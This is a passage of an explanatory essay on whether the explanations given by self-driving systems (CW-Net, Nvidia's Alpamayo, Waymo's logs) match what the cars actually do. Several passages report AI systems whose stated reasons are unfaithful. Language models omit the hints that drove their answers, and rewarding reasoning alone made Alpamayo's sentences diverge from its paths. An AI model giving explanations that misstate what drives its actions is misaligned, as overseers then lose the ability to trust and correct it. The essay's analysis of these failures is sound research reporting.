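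For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 scenes contain a stopped vehicle ahead. With a recall of 77 per cent, the classifier finds 77 of them and misses 23. With a precision of 23 per cent, those 77 are less than a quarter of its positive answers, which total about 335. The other 258 or so are for scenes labelled as having no stopped vehicle ahead.

These are averages over the concepts, so a particular concept may do much better or worse. The paper also gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.31. Putting the two averages into the formula for F1 would give 0.35:

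$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.23 \times 0.77}{0.23 + 0.77} \approx 0.35$$

The gap probably arises because the researchers calculated F1 for each concept before averaging.

MIT News' report on the *Nature* version, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, says CW-Net can identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings because the researchers trained it on 130 million examples, with several labelled concepts in each scene. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the validation results in the paper's supplement still show classification errors, so a readable label may not match what is on the road.

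An explanation can be useful even when its label is wrong. If the planner treats an empty road as though a stopped vehicle were on it, an accurate account of the planner has to include that mistake. The cone case below depends on this point.

### Parked cars near a pick-up zone

The researchers tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot. A safety driver drove the car between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each one, and took over if the car did something unsafe. A support engineer and a researcher rode along. The screen showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path and the concept percentages.

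In one place the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. But the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver moved the car farther from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car set off.

This test supports the idea that the parked cars were the cue, but moving the test car changed its position relative to the zone, the kerb and everything else, as well as its distance from the parked vehicles. It would have been better to leave the test car in place and move the parked vehicles. The researchers also compared the concept's value with the car's speed across their tests and fitted a threshold, which accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this event.

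The pick-up-zone test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier runs beside the original scoring layer, so the percentages do not affect the choice of path. They are a post-hoc explanation, like the heat maps of Nvidia's car. The evidence that they were right comes from moving the car, not from the design of the network.

### A cone and a stopped vehicle that was not there

At another location the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was in front of it. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the planner was matching the scene with training scenes that had this label, in which drivers normally stop.

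They removed the cone, and the car stopped again in the same place. To compare the two stops, they stretched the recordings in time until they lined up, then measured the distance between the curves, where 0 means they are identical. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's value and 1.6 for the speed. The average distance between random events was above 200, but this is a weak comparison, since one event may be a stop and the other steady driving. A comparison with stops at other places would better show how unusual this match was.

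The experiment is strong evidence against the cone as the cause, because the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. It is weaker evidence for the phantom vehicle. Something else present in both runs, such as the layout of the map at that spot, could have caused the stop, and the concept's value would still have been the same in both. The real cue is unknown, but the label narrows the search, because an engineer can now look for whatever in the scene's description makes $z_i$ resemble the lists from scenes with stopped vehicles.

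The researchers also found that across their tests the car tended to slow down when the value of this concept rose above 50 per cent. But the slowing may partly cause the rise. In the labelled scenes, a car that approaches a stopped vehicle is usually braking, and the description $s$ includes the car itself. The classifier could therefore have learned to respond partly to the car's own slowing, much as the networks in the inertia studies responded to their own zero speed. The peak came before the car had fully stopped, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because braking begins before a car stops. Replaying the approach with the car's own speed held constant in $s$ would show how much of the peak remains.

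Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and ultimately resolve the problem. He does not describe the repair, which would have revealed more about the cause than the label did.

### Safe stops for a cyclist

In the third case, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist who was crossing, swaying or standing still, and the car stopped safely each time, as intended. The researchers had told the driver to hand over control only at a speed that felt safe. The car continues from that speed, so the driver's choice of speed was a practical measure of their confidence.

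Throughout these runs, "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed and became more cautious. In the first round the car had taken a running start from far back, but in the second the driver switched on self-driving from a standstill closer to the cyclist, so the car approached slowly.

The engineers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have ended in a collision, and a rule-based backup system overrode it and braked. Someone watching only the car's movements would have concluded that it handled cyclists well.

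The low percentage alone could not have shown that the planner was failing to account for the cyclist. A reading below 1 per cent can also appear when the planner does account for the cyclist but the classifier fails to recognise the concept, which happens in about a quarter of true cases on average. The driver could reasonably act on a doubtful reading because extra caution does little harm. The opposite error would be more dangerous. If the screen showed "close to cyclist" at 90 per cent while the reward layer gave that concept hardly any weight, the driver would be reassured by a signal that did not make the car brake.

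The 2024 paper gives two accounts of the cause. In describing the test, Kenny and colleagues blame the missing input features. In their conclusion, they suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the focal loss, a training penalty that gives more weight to examples the network finds hard, was ineffective. The difference affects the repair, because more recordings of cyclists will not teach the planner to avoid them if it receives nothing that identifies a cyclist. The Rundown, reporting on the *Nature* version, gives the missing input as the cause, and MIT News says that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist.

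### What "faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the scores come only from $c_i$, and any change to the numbers in $c_i$ could change the car's path. This is an advantage over the earlier methods, such as Nvidia's heat map, which did not use the layers that chose the steering angle.

The formula guarantees that the numbers determine the choice, but not that the names describe the numbers, which there are several reasons to doubt.

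The labels describe a type of scene, and the scene is the same for every candidate path. If the classifier only named the scene, it would give every path the same list $c_i$, so every path would get the same score and the planner could not choose between them. The entries must therefore differ from path to path, and these differences decide where the car goes. A driver sees only the values for the winning path.

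Suppose, for example, that only one concept matters, "approaching stopped vehicle", and that the reward layer doubles its raw score.

| | Raw score, path that stops | Raw score, path that continues | What the car does | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scene | 1.0 | 0.8 | Stops | 73% |
| Second scene | 1.0 | 1.2 | Continues | 77% |

The percentage is higher in the scene where the car drives on than in the first scene, where it stopped because of a difference of 0.2 between two paths. That difference never appears on the screen. The architecture does not connect the percentage to the car's behaviour, so the researchers' finding that braking tends to follow a value above 50 per cent is useful because it provides a connection based on observation.

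The conversion to percentages also hides differences between raw scores. Scores of −5 and −10 become about 0.7 and 0.005 per cent, so both look like "no cyclist" on the screen. But according to the formulas in the 2024 version, the reward layer receives the raw scores. The second is twice as far from zero as the first, which may change the choice of path.

The test results also suggest that the units carry details beyond their names. If three out of four positive labels are wrong and the car still drives as well as before, most of the wrong labels cannot have had the effect their names suggest, or the car would have stopped constantly for vehicles that were not there. The reward layer also could not imitate the original planner this closely if the units carried only the type of scene, because a planner that knew only that could not decide how sharply to steer round a parked van. A unit called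 "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore combine stopped vehicles with gentle braking, narrow gaps or something no one has a word for.

An engineer could test the label directly because the design makes the concept easy to change. In the cone case, they would set the raw score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to the same moderate value on every path and rerun the approach. If the car drove past, the unit had caused the stop. To check whether the label is accurate, they would put a real stopped vehicle on a clear road, then a parked trailer or a large box, and record which raised the score.

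The explanation is also faithful only to the modified planner, which is the one that stopped beside the cone. Its overall results were within 1 per cent of the original's, but two planners with equal averages can still make different choices at a particular kerb, so an explanation of the modified planner's stop is only indirect evidence about the original. The parallel variant from the pick-up zone leaves the original planner in control, but without the guarantee that the concepts determine the choice.

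Other parts of the car can also cause a stop. In Tomov's account of the cyclist, the backup system braked while the concept for cyclists was barely active. This contradicts his statement, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The concepts don't explain the trajectory generator, $G$, either. If every path that $G$ proposes ends in a stop, the car will stop whatever the concepts are. Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth case of unexpected braking because the generator was at fault.

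Finally, the explanation does not show why the concept appeared. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the car stops because the scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why the planner treats them as similar. Their earlier method, the prototype-wrapper network, compared a scene with particular stored examples, so an engineer could look at the matching example and see what the two had in common. The researchers gave this up to use general types instead, which they consider more robust, and suggest that future systems could use both.

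They also think types help identify the training cause, because each concept points to training data that influences the car's behaviour at that moment. But the researchers trained the classifier after freezing the encoders, so a high value shows which labelled scenes the current one resembles. To show that those scenes taught the planner to stop, someone would have to remove them from the training data, retrain the planner and drive it past the same spot. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with the coin by changing the share of levels in which it moved.

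### Whether the explanations help people predict the car

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. A safety driver mainly needs to know when the car is about to do something wrong, and the track tests offer some evidence that CW-Net helps with this. But the tests covered a few situations with an experienced driver and two specialists on board, and the explanations were most informative in cases the researchers selected because the driver had misunderstood the car.

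The *Nature* version adds two online studies. The Rundown reports that nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts took part in one. The other concerned situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The researchers analysed the answers of 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared the concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement in the online studies significant.

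Surprising events are the right ones to measure because a person who assumes that a car will keep doing what it is doing will be right most of the time. An average over ordinary driving would therefore be a poor measure of whether they could foresee a phantom stop. The comparison was also fairly demanding, because an attentive driver would notice speed and steering without any display.

The larger study provides limited evidence about the planner. A person was driving in its recordings, which came from public roads around Las Vegas, so the concept layer did not produce the car's movements. A label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" could help viewers foresee a stop simply because it describes the road, since almost any driver would stop there. That helps a person who has to supervise a car, but a reliable object detector with captions might work equally well. The track tests are better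 evidence that the concepts reveal what the planner is doing, especially where the concepts did not match the road, but those tests involved the fewest people.

These studies replace one in the 2024 version, in which 120 people saw reconstructions of the three road cases and rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea. People who had seen the concept explanations agreed less. This shows that they accepted the correction, but a person can accept that a cone was not the cause and still be unable to predict where the car will stop next.

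Nobody has established whether CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown notes that the researchers describe it on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios and with only one type of planner. They also report that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production version would have to avoid distracting them. In the cyclist tests, the driver learned from the display over many runs and adjusted the speed before each new one. On a public road, a supervising driver might have two seconds to read "close to cyclist, below 1%", remember that the car had detected the cyclist anyway, and decide whether to brake.

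## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Nvidia's engineers relied on heat maps to explain their 2016 car, and Motional's test car showed its safety driver percentages for a fixed list of concepts. Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia, instead writes a short sentence about what the car will do and why, then outputs a path. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Alpamayo in Las Vegas in January 2026. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that he called it the first "thinking, reasoning" AI for autonomous vehicles. B2B News (2026) quotes his claim that in every scenario the car "tells you what it's going to do". According to eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking*, he said that it also gives the reason.

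A passenger who reads "stopping for the red light" will probably believe that the car is about to stop and that the red light is the cause. But the car can stop for a different reason. The follow-the-leader car, for example, could print this sentence at every red light in rush hour while stopping only because the car ahead had stopped.

### Reasons written by onlookers

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model. Nvidia's engineers built it from a network that could already answer questions about pictures. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), in which Nvidia's researchers describe the first version, draws on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The recordings contain no reasons, so the researchers added them to 700,000 short video segments. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of these in four steps:

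1. They chose clips in which the driver clearly made a decision, such as stopping for a light or moving round an obstacle.
2. They marked the moment of decision, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changed. For a car setting off at a traffic light, they used the frame in which the light turned green if that came later.
3. An annotator watched only the two seconds before that moment and listed what could have influenced the driver, such as other road users, signs and lights.
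4. The annotator then watched the next six seconds, chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking them to the items from step 3.

Separating the last two steps keeps annotators from explaining a stop by something that happened afterwards. AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest, using the video and a record of the car's motion. The researchers also had GPT-5 grade labels using true-or-false questions, and its verdicts matched human verdicts 92 per cent of the time.

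The labels are explanations written by onlookers, and nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. The model therefore learns to write what an onlooker would write. For example, if the car is not first in the queue at a red light, annotators are supposed to name the stopped car ahead as the cause and leave out the light. This rule is sensible, but the driver may have seen the light first and started braking because of it.

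### From the sentence to the path

The model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, writes the sentence, and then generates the path. A smaller network attached to the main one, called the action expert, computes the path as 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair gives the acceleration and the curvature of the path for a tenth of a second. The expert starts from random numbers $a_0$ and corrects them in steps:

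$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta \, v(a_t,\, o,\, \text{reason})$$

Here $v$ is the learned correction, $o$ is the images and the car's motion, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1, so a step size $\delta$ of 0.2 gives five corrections. Each correction can depend on both the images and the sentence, but the formula doesn't force $v$ to use the sentence. Motional's planner is stricter because it computes its path scores only from the concepts.

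Writing the sentence takes about 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each plan, but the model drives better than a version trained on paths alone. On difficult scenes, the average error of the best of its six proposed paths was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for the other version. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of runs, down from 17 per cent. It had close encounters with other road users in 3 per cent of runs, down from 4 per cent, a difference smaller than the margin of error. In a road test, a car running the model stopped at a red light, waited, and turned when the light went green, while the model described each stage in text.

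These results show that training with reasons helped, but the car may not use its sentence when it drives. Learning to write reasons may instead have taught the shared part of the network to detect more of the scene.

### Rewarding sentences that match the path

After training by imitation alone, the model's sentence often did not match its path. In one example, the text correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. Codevilla and colleagues' cars had the same fault, and here a correct sentence did not prevent it.

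The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produced several pairs of sentence and path, and training made the pairs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had three parts:

- **Reasoning.** Another AI model compared the sentence with the label and graded it from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement.** A rule-based program translated the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracted the intended movement from the sentence. The pair earned 1 if the two matched in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
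- **Path quality.** The model lost points for collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

They tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
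| Plus reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the reasoning, the model's stated reasons improved but matched its paths less often. An engineer judging the model by its explanations would have preferred the version whose explanations were a worse guide to its driving. The agreement reward corrected this, but the gain from 0.62 to 0.85 is on the same kind of measure that the training optimised.

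The agreement score also can't show why the sentence and the path agree. Training may have taught the model to choose a path that follows the sentence, or to write a sentence describing the path it would have chosen from the images anyway. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that when text and path come from the same visual features, the text may only justify the action after the fact.

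*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives a stricter definition of a faithful model. Its steps of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_K$ form a chain between the observation $o$ and the action $a$:

$$p(z, a \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1) \cdots p(z_K \mid z_{K-1})\; p(a \mid z_K)$$

The action depends only on the last step. In Alpamayo, the corresponding term is $p(\text{path} \mid o, \text{reason})$, so the path depends on the observation both directly and through the stated reason. Measuring how much the stated reason contributes requires changing it and checking how the path changes.

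### Editing the reason

In the edit-the-reason test, researchers keep the images the same, replace the model's sentence, and let the model compute a new path. If they change "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path ahead is clear" and the car still plans to stop, the original sentence did not cause the stop.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. A network may react slightly to any new wording, so they also reworded each sentence without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect:

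$$\Delta = d_{\text{edited}} - d_{\text{reworded}}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the path the model produced with its own sentence. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a harmless rewording moves it by 0.3, $\Delta$ is 0.6. For scale, they also blanked out the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the results in metres, on 799 scenes for ORION and 349 for the other models.

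| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deleted | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.112 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.261 | −0.018 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

The presence of a normal sentence affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning, and even its largest response was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison probably understates the sentence's influence, because blanking the cameras is an extreme change, whereas swapping "nudge left" for "nudge right" should move the path by only a metre or so.

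Deleting the sentence changed Alpamayo-1.5's path no more than rewording it did. A contradictory sentence can change the path, but the model apparently doesn't need a sentence to plan its path, perhaps because the images already supply the same information. Kim and Canny's filter could likewise miss the lane lines if other parts of the image duplicate their information.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited sentences were accurate. In scenes where a model's sentence committed it to the left or the right, they recorded on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its sentence in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

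AutoVLA's sentences therefore match its paths, although what the sentences say has little influence on the paths. The sentences and paths may both depend on something else in the input, such as the route instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's sentences influence its paths but are a poor guide to the car's direction. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because its labels define a nudge within the lane as a temporary shift. A car that moves right to pass a truck and then returns can end up on either side of where it started, and a bend in the road could have the same effect.

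Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and Alpamayo-1.5, which had. The difference between the two models' results suggests that this training made the path depend more on the meaning of the sentence, although it didn't make the path and the sentence agree more often on left and right.

The researchers then removed the object that the model had named as its reason from the images, checked the result by hand and ran the model again. The new sentences never treated the removed object as still present, but the new path did not always follow the new sentence. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's sentence changed from describing a nudge to the right to describing a nudge to the left, while the path stayed nearly the same.

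According to Manalu and colleagues, an earlier study by Song and colleagues, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and written background information. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the background information. Because the study compared different trained models, the results don't show whether a model that has the reasoning uses it.

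### A green light and an empty road

Two other studies of Alpamayo-1.5 reached opposite conclusions. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reason with five others, including that the signal had turned red and the car should brake at once, that a pedestrian was approaching, and that the car should turn left. The path didn't change, even when they hid the images and the car's recent motion from the model. The new reasons also had no effect on the paths of OpenREAD, another driving model, as long as it had the images, but without them its paths began to follow the new reasons.

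This was a single scene, so it proves only that the sentence can be irrelevant. The scene came from the nuScenes dataset, whose format differs from the one Nvidia designed Alpamayo for.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) found that inserted reasons strongly affected driving on empty roads in the CARLA simulator. Given a reason to brake, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to go about one standard deviation slower. In closed-loop driving, a car given a sentence about another vehicle was 20.1 metres behind the normal run after 5.9 seconds, roughly a third of the route. The effect on Alpamayo-R1 was three to five times weaker.

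On another empty route, Alpamayo-1.5 tended to get stuck, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers inserted a reason to accelerate, it completed the route in every trial. This is the closest these studies come to a counterfactual test on a stuck car, and it shows that an inserted sentence can get the car moving. To show that the invented obstacles had kept it stuck, the researchers would also need to insert a neutral sentence, because a reason to accelerate might overcome some other cause.

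The disagreement probably has several causes. CARLA's images look unlike Alpamayo's training data, so the sentence may influence the driving more there than on real roads. Small effects can also add up in the closed-loop test, but not in a single plan. Manalu and colleagues found that the words have some influence and the images have much more. Their results are the best guide to ordinary driving because they come from hundreds of recorded scenes in the model's own format.

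Making the text influence the driving more would not necessarily be safer. If a good driving model wrongly writes that a light is red, it should rely on its cameras and drive on. But the more often it overrides its text, the less the text explains its driving.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that the agreement reward also discourages any reasoning that doesn't fit a typical path. On questions about which things in a scene affect the car, Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, against 70.6 per cent for Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model they compared it with, and 45.8 per cent for guessing. The evidence is thin, because they compared only three reward designs and retrained none of the models. They also marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it, which may have lowered the score of a model built to produce paths.

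### What language models leave out

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had already tested whether language models report their own reasoning accurately. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the model argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had prompted it.

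Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of signals estimated the sum while another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, who explain it that way. Alpamayo similarly learned its sentences from the annotators' labels.

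These experiments used planted hints or a question asked afterwards, so they might exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for it without hints, for example by asking a model two questions that cannot have the same answer. Some models gave the same answer to both and supported it with different arguments. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one kind of hint. The review also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily a reader can follow what drives a model's answers. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor.

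For a driving model, the most worrying omission would be a shortcut such as the follow-the-leader rule.

### What the sentences are good for

A sentence is still easier to read than a heat map, and it can describe things missing from a fixed list of concepts. In one of the sentences that Manalu and colleagues edited, the car resumes speed because the signal at a toll gate has turned green, and such a list might not include toll-gate signals.

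A model's sentences can help an engineer find errors even when those sentences didn't cause its behaviour. The animals and speed bumps mentioned in the stuck car's text were a clue to how the network had interpreted the simulated road. The phrase "approaching stopped vehicle" on Motional's screen was a similar clue. The engineer still has to test such clues by changing the scene.

People may be able to correct a machine by editing its written reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested this on a simulated robot that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The study gave the robot a corrupted instruction, then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Wrong text made the robot's behaviour worse, so anyone who can edit the reasoning can also do damage.

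Stating reasons only helps if the actions depend on the text, and imitation alone may not achieve that. In *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), robots that had learned to write reasons by copying examples had their success rate fall by 32.0 points when the dynamics of the task changed, almost the same as the 31.6-point fall for robots that wrote no reasons. The paper concludes that training has to reward the whole chain of reasoning and action for completing the task.

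Another approach is to check whether the words match the actions while the machine is running. *Do What You Say* (2025) presents a way to verify whether a robot's actions will produce what its written plan describes. A reliable match may be enough for a safety driver, whatever caused the movement. Nvidia's agreement score of 0.83 is not reliable enough, since about one sentence in six did not match the path.

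Nvidia has released newer versions since these tests, and none of the editing studies covers them. Jiemian's *Nvidia Releases Alpamayo 2 Super Self-Driving Model* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that this version became available for commercial use in August 2026 and that Nvidia refined it with reinforcement learning. Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) addresses the problem of fitting such models into a car's computer, where every word of a reason takes time to generate.

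CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks* reports that Einride, a Swedish truck company, will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode". The model will plan alongside the existing software and the human driver without controlling the truck, and Einride plans to evaluate it live on the road in the second half of 2027. Shadow mode can show how often the model's sentences match its planned paths, but not whether a wrong sentence would gradually bring the truck to a halt, because the model won't be controlling the truck.

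## Waymo's robotaxi: surprises, assertive driving and recalls

By March 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars on the road and was giving about half a million driverless rides a week. When one of the cars does something odd, there is no safety driver to describe it, so engineers rely on the log, which records what the sensors registered, what the software detected and what the car did.

### The pedestrian behind the bus

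Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described one such log in *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, a March 2026 episode of the Cheeky Pint podcast. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a bus crossed in front of it and stopped, partly blocking its lane. The light turned green and the car began to edge round the bus. The software then registered a pedestrian hidden behind the bus. The car slowed and went a little wider, and a pedestrian walked out from behind the bus.

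Dolgov at first suspected noise or a coincidence, because radar should not pass through a large metal box, and reflections and passengers blocked the cameras' view through the windows. He eventually concluded that some laser pulses from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures what bounces back, had travelled under the bus and returned what he called "a little bit of very noisy reflection of the movement of the person's feet". He says this was enough for the software to detect a likely pedestrian and predict what they would do.

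The log supports much of this account, because it contains the faint reflections, the detection and the car's change of course. But it doesn't prove that the detection depended on the reflections. People often walk round a bus that has just stopped, so the network might have learned to expect someone there. Or the sensors might have picked up the person before the bus arrived, and the software kept track of them. A general expectation about buses probably wouldn't put a person in the right place, moving the right way, so an accurate position in the log would be evidence against the first explanation, but it wouldn't rule out the second.

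### Replaying the log with one thing missing

Log replay can test these explanations. Engineers run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software, first unchanged, to check that the pedestrian appears again. They then delete the reflections from under the bus and repeat the run. If $x$ is the recorded data, $u$ the reflections from under the bus, and $p$ the probability that the software gives to a pedestrian at that spot, the effect of the reflections is

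$$\Delta = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } u)$$

If deleting the reflections lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, the network was using them. If the probability falls only to 0.75, the network had another source of information. The engineers would also need a control, because any hole in the data might disturb the network. They could delete the same number of reflections from another part of the scene, much as Mini and colleagues swapped random channels in the maze network. They could also test the explanation in reverse by adding the foot reflections to a recording of a bus with nobody behind it.

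A replay is an open-loop test, meaning the recorded data doesn't respond to the car's actions. It is reliable only until the edit would make the car behave differently. If the car would have carried on instead of slowing, the next second of data was recorded from the wrong position. A replay can show whether the detection depended on the pedestrian's feet, but engineers need a simulator to find out whether the car would have hit the pedestrian.

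Dolgov described inspecting the sensor data, but not deleting part of it and running the software again. His example is also a single log, which he remembered because it impressed him. Software that registers a person from a few weak reflections may also register people who are not there, and Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. A count of how often they slowed beside a bus when nobody was there would show how far to trust this ability.

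### One large model, three teachers and a smaller model in the car

Dolgov attributes the car's success partly to the way Waymo builds its software. When the company published ChauffeurNet in 2018, its planner was still mostly rule-based. He says that the fifth generation of the system, which Waymo's public service was using at the time of the interview, made AI the backbone. The previous generation had used many small learned models. In Cheeky Pint he describes the current process roughly as follows:

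1. Waymo trains a large foundation model, which is too big to run in a car, to capture how the physical world works and what good driving is.
2. Engineers specialise it into three large "teachers". The driver chooses how to drive, the simulator generates realistic traffic, and the critic finds interesting events and grades the driving in them.
3. Each teacher trains a smaller, faster "student" to reproduce what it does, a process called distillation. The driver's student becomes the backbone of the software in the car.

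Dolgov says copying human drivers is not enough for a car without a safety driver, so Waymo adds reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in the simulator and the critic helps supply the reward.

Dolgov calls the system end-to-end because training can adjust every layer, from the sensors to the chosen path. But Waymo adds a structured description of the scene, with objects, roads, signs and speed limits, to the network's internal signals. This makes simulation more efficient and rewards easier to define. It also lets Waymo run what he calls safety validation layers, which can check the car's driving against that description in real time. He did not say what these checks test. An engineer explaining a sudden stop would need to know whether the learned driver or a check had caused it. Motional's backup system, for example, hid a weakness in its planner by braking for a cyclist.

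The structured description also let Dolgov find the pedestrian in the log. In a system that went straight from sensor data to a path, he would have seen only that the car slowed and moved over. He thinks it would be very difficult, though not impossible, for a black box trained only by imitation to handle the bus as well. To test this, Waymo would have to train a version without the structured description and run it on the same log.

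Building the software this way makes it harder to find what in training caused a habit. The cause might be the foundation model's data, a mistaken grade by the critic, unrealistic pedestrians in the simulator, or an error in distillation. Dolgov says that improvements to the foundation model spread through everything built on it, and a flaw there could presumably spread too. Engineers could narrow the search by giving the same scene to the teacher and the student. If only the student shows the habit, the cause is probably in the distillation.

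### Confident on purpose

In 2025 people in San Francisco began to notice that Waymo's cars, once known for their caution, were driving more boldly. Bindley (2025) collected their reports in the Wall Street Journal, in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Cars accelerated the moment a light turned green. At a four-way stop, one set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. Another started moving as soon as a man on a crosswalk had walked past its front. In September, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign.

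Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo's comments cover only some of the reported behaviour:

| Reported behaviour | Waymo's comment |
|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Intended |
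| Rolling through a stop without fully stopping | Not intended: the company designs its cars to stop fully |
| Illegal U-turn in San Bruno | None on single incidents, though a remote operator apologised to the police |
| Quick starts, unsignalled lane change | None on single incidents |

Waymo deliberately changed the cars' general manner of driving and at least one specific behaviour, but that doesn't explain the other changes. A change to one setting can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. Suppose training deducts 0.5 points for rolling through a stop sign and 0.1 points for each second of delay, and a full stop takes three seconds longer. Stopping loses only 0.3 points, so the policy learns to stop. If engineers raise the delay penalty to 0.2 points a second to get cars past delivery trucks, stopping loses 0.6 points, which is more than rolling through does. The cars start to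 roll through stop signs, although nobody changed the penalty for doing so.

Waymo has not published its rewards, so this is only one possible explanation for the rolling stops. The cars could also have copied them from human drivers. One San Franciscan interviewed by Bindley says she does rolling stops when she considers it safe, and the training data for a policy that learned from local drivers would include many of them. The car may have made the U-turn because it failed to detect the sign or because its map was wrong, not because of its confidence. Waymo could replay the log of the U-turn through the software from before and after the tuning. If both versions made the turn, the tuning did not cause it.

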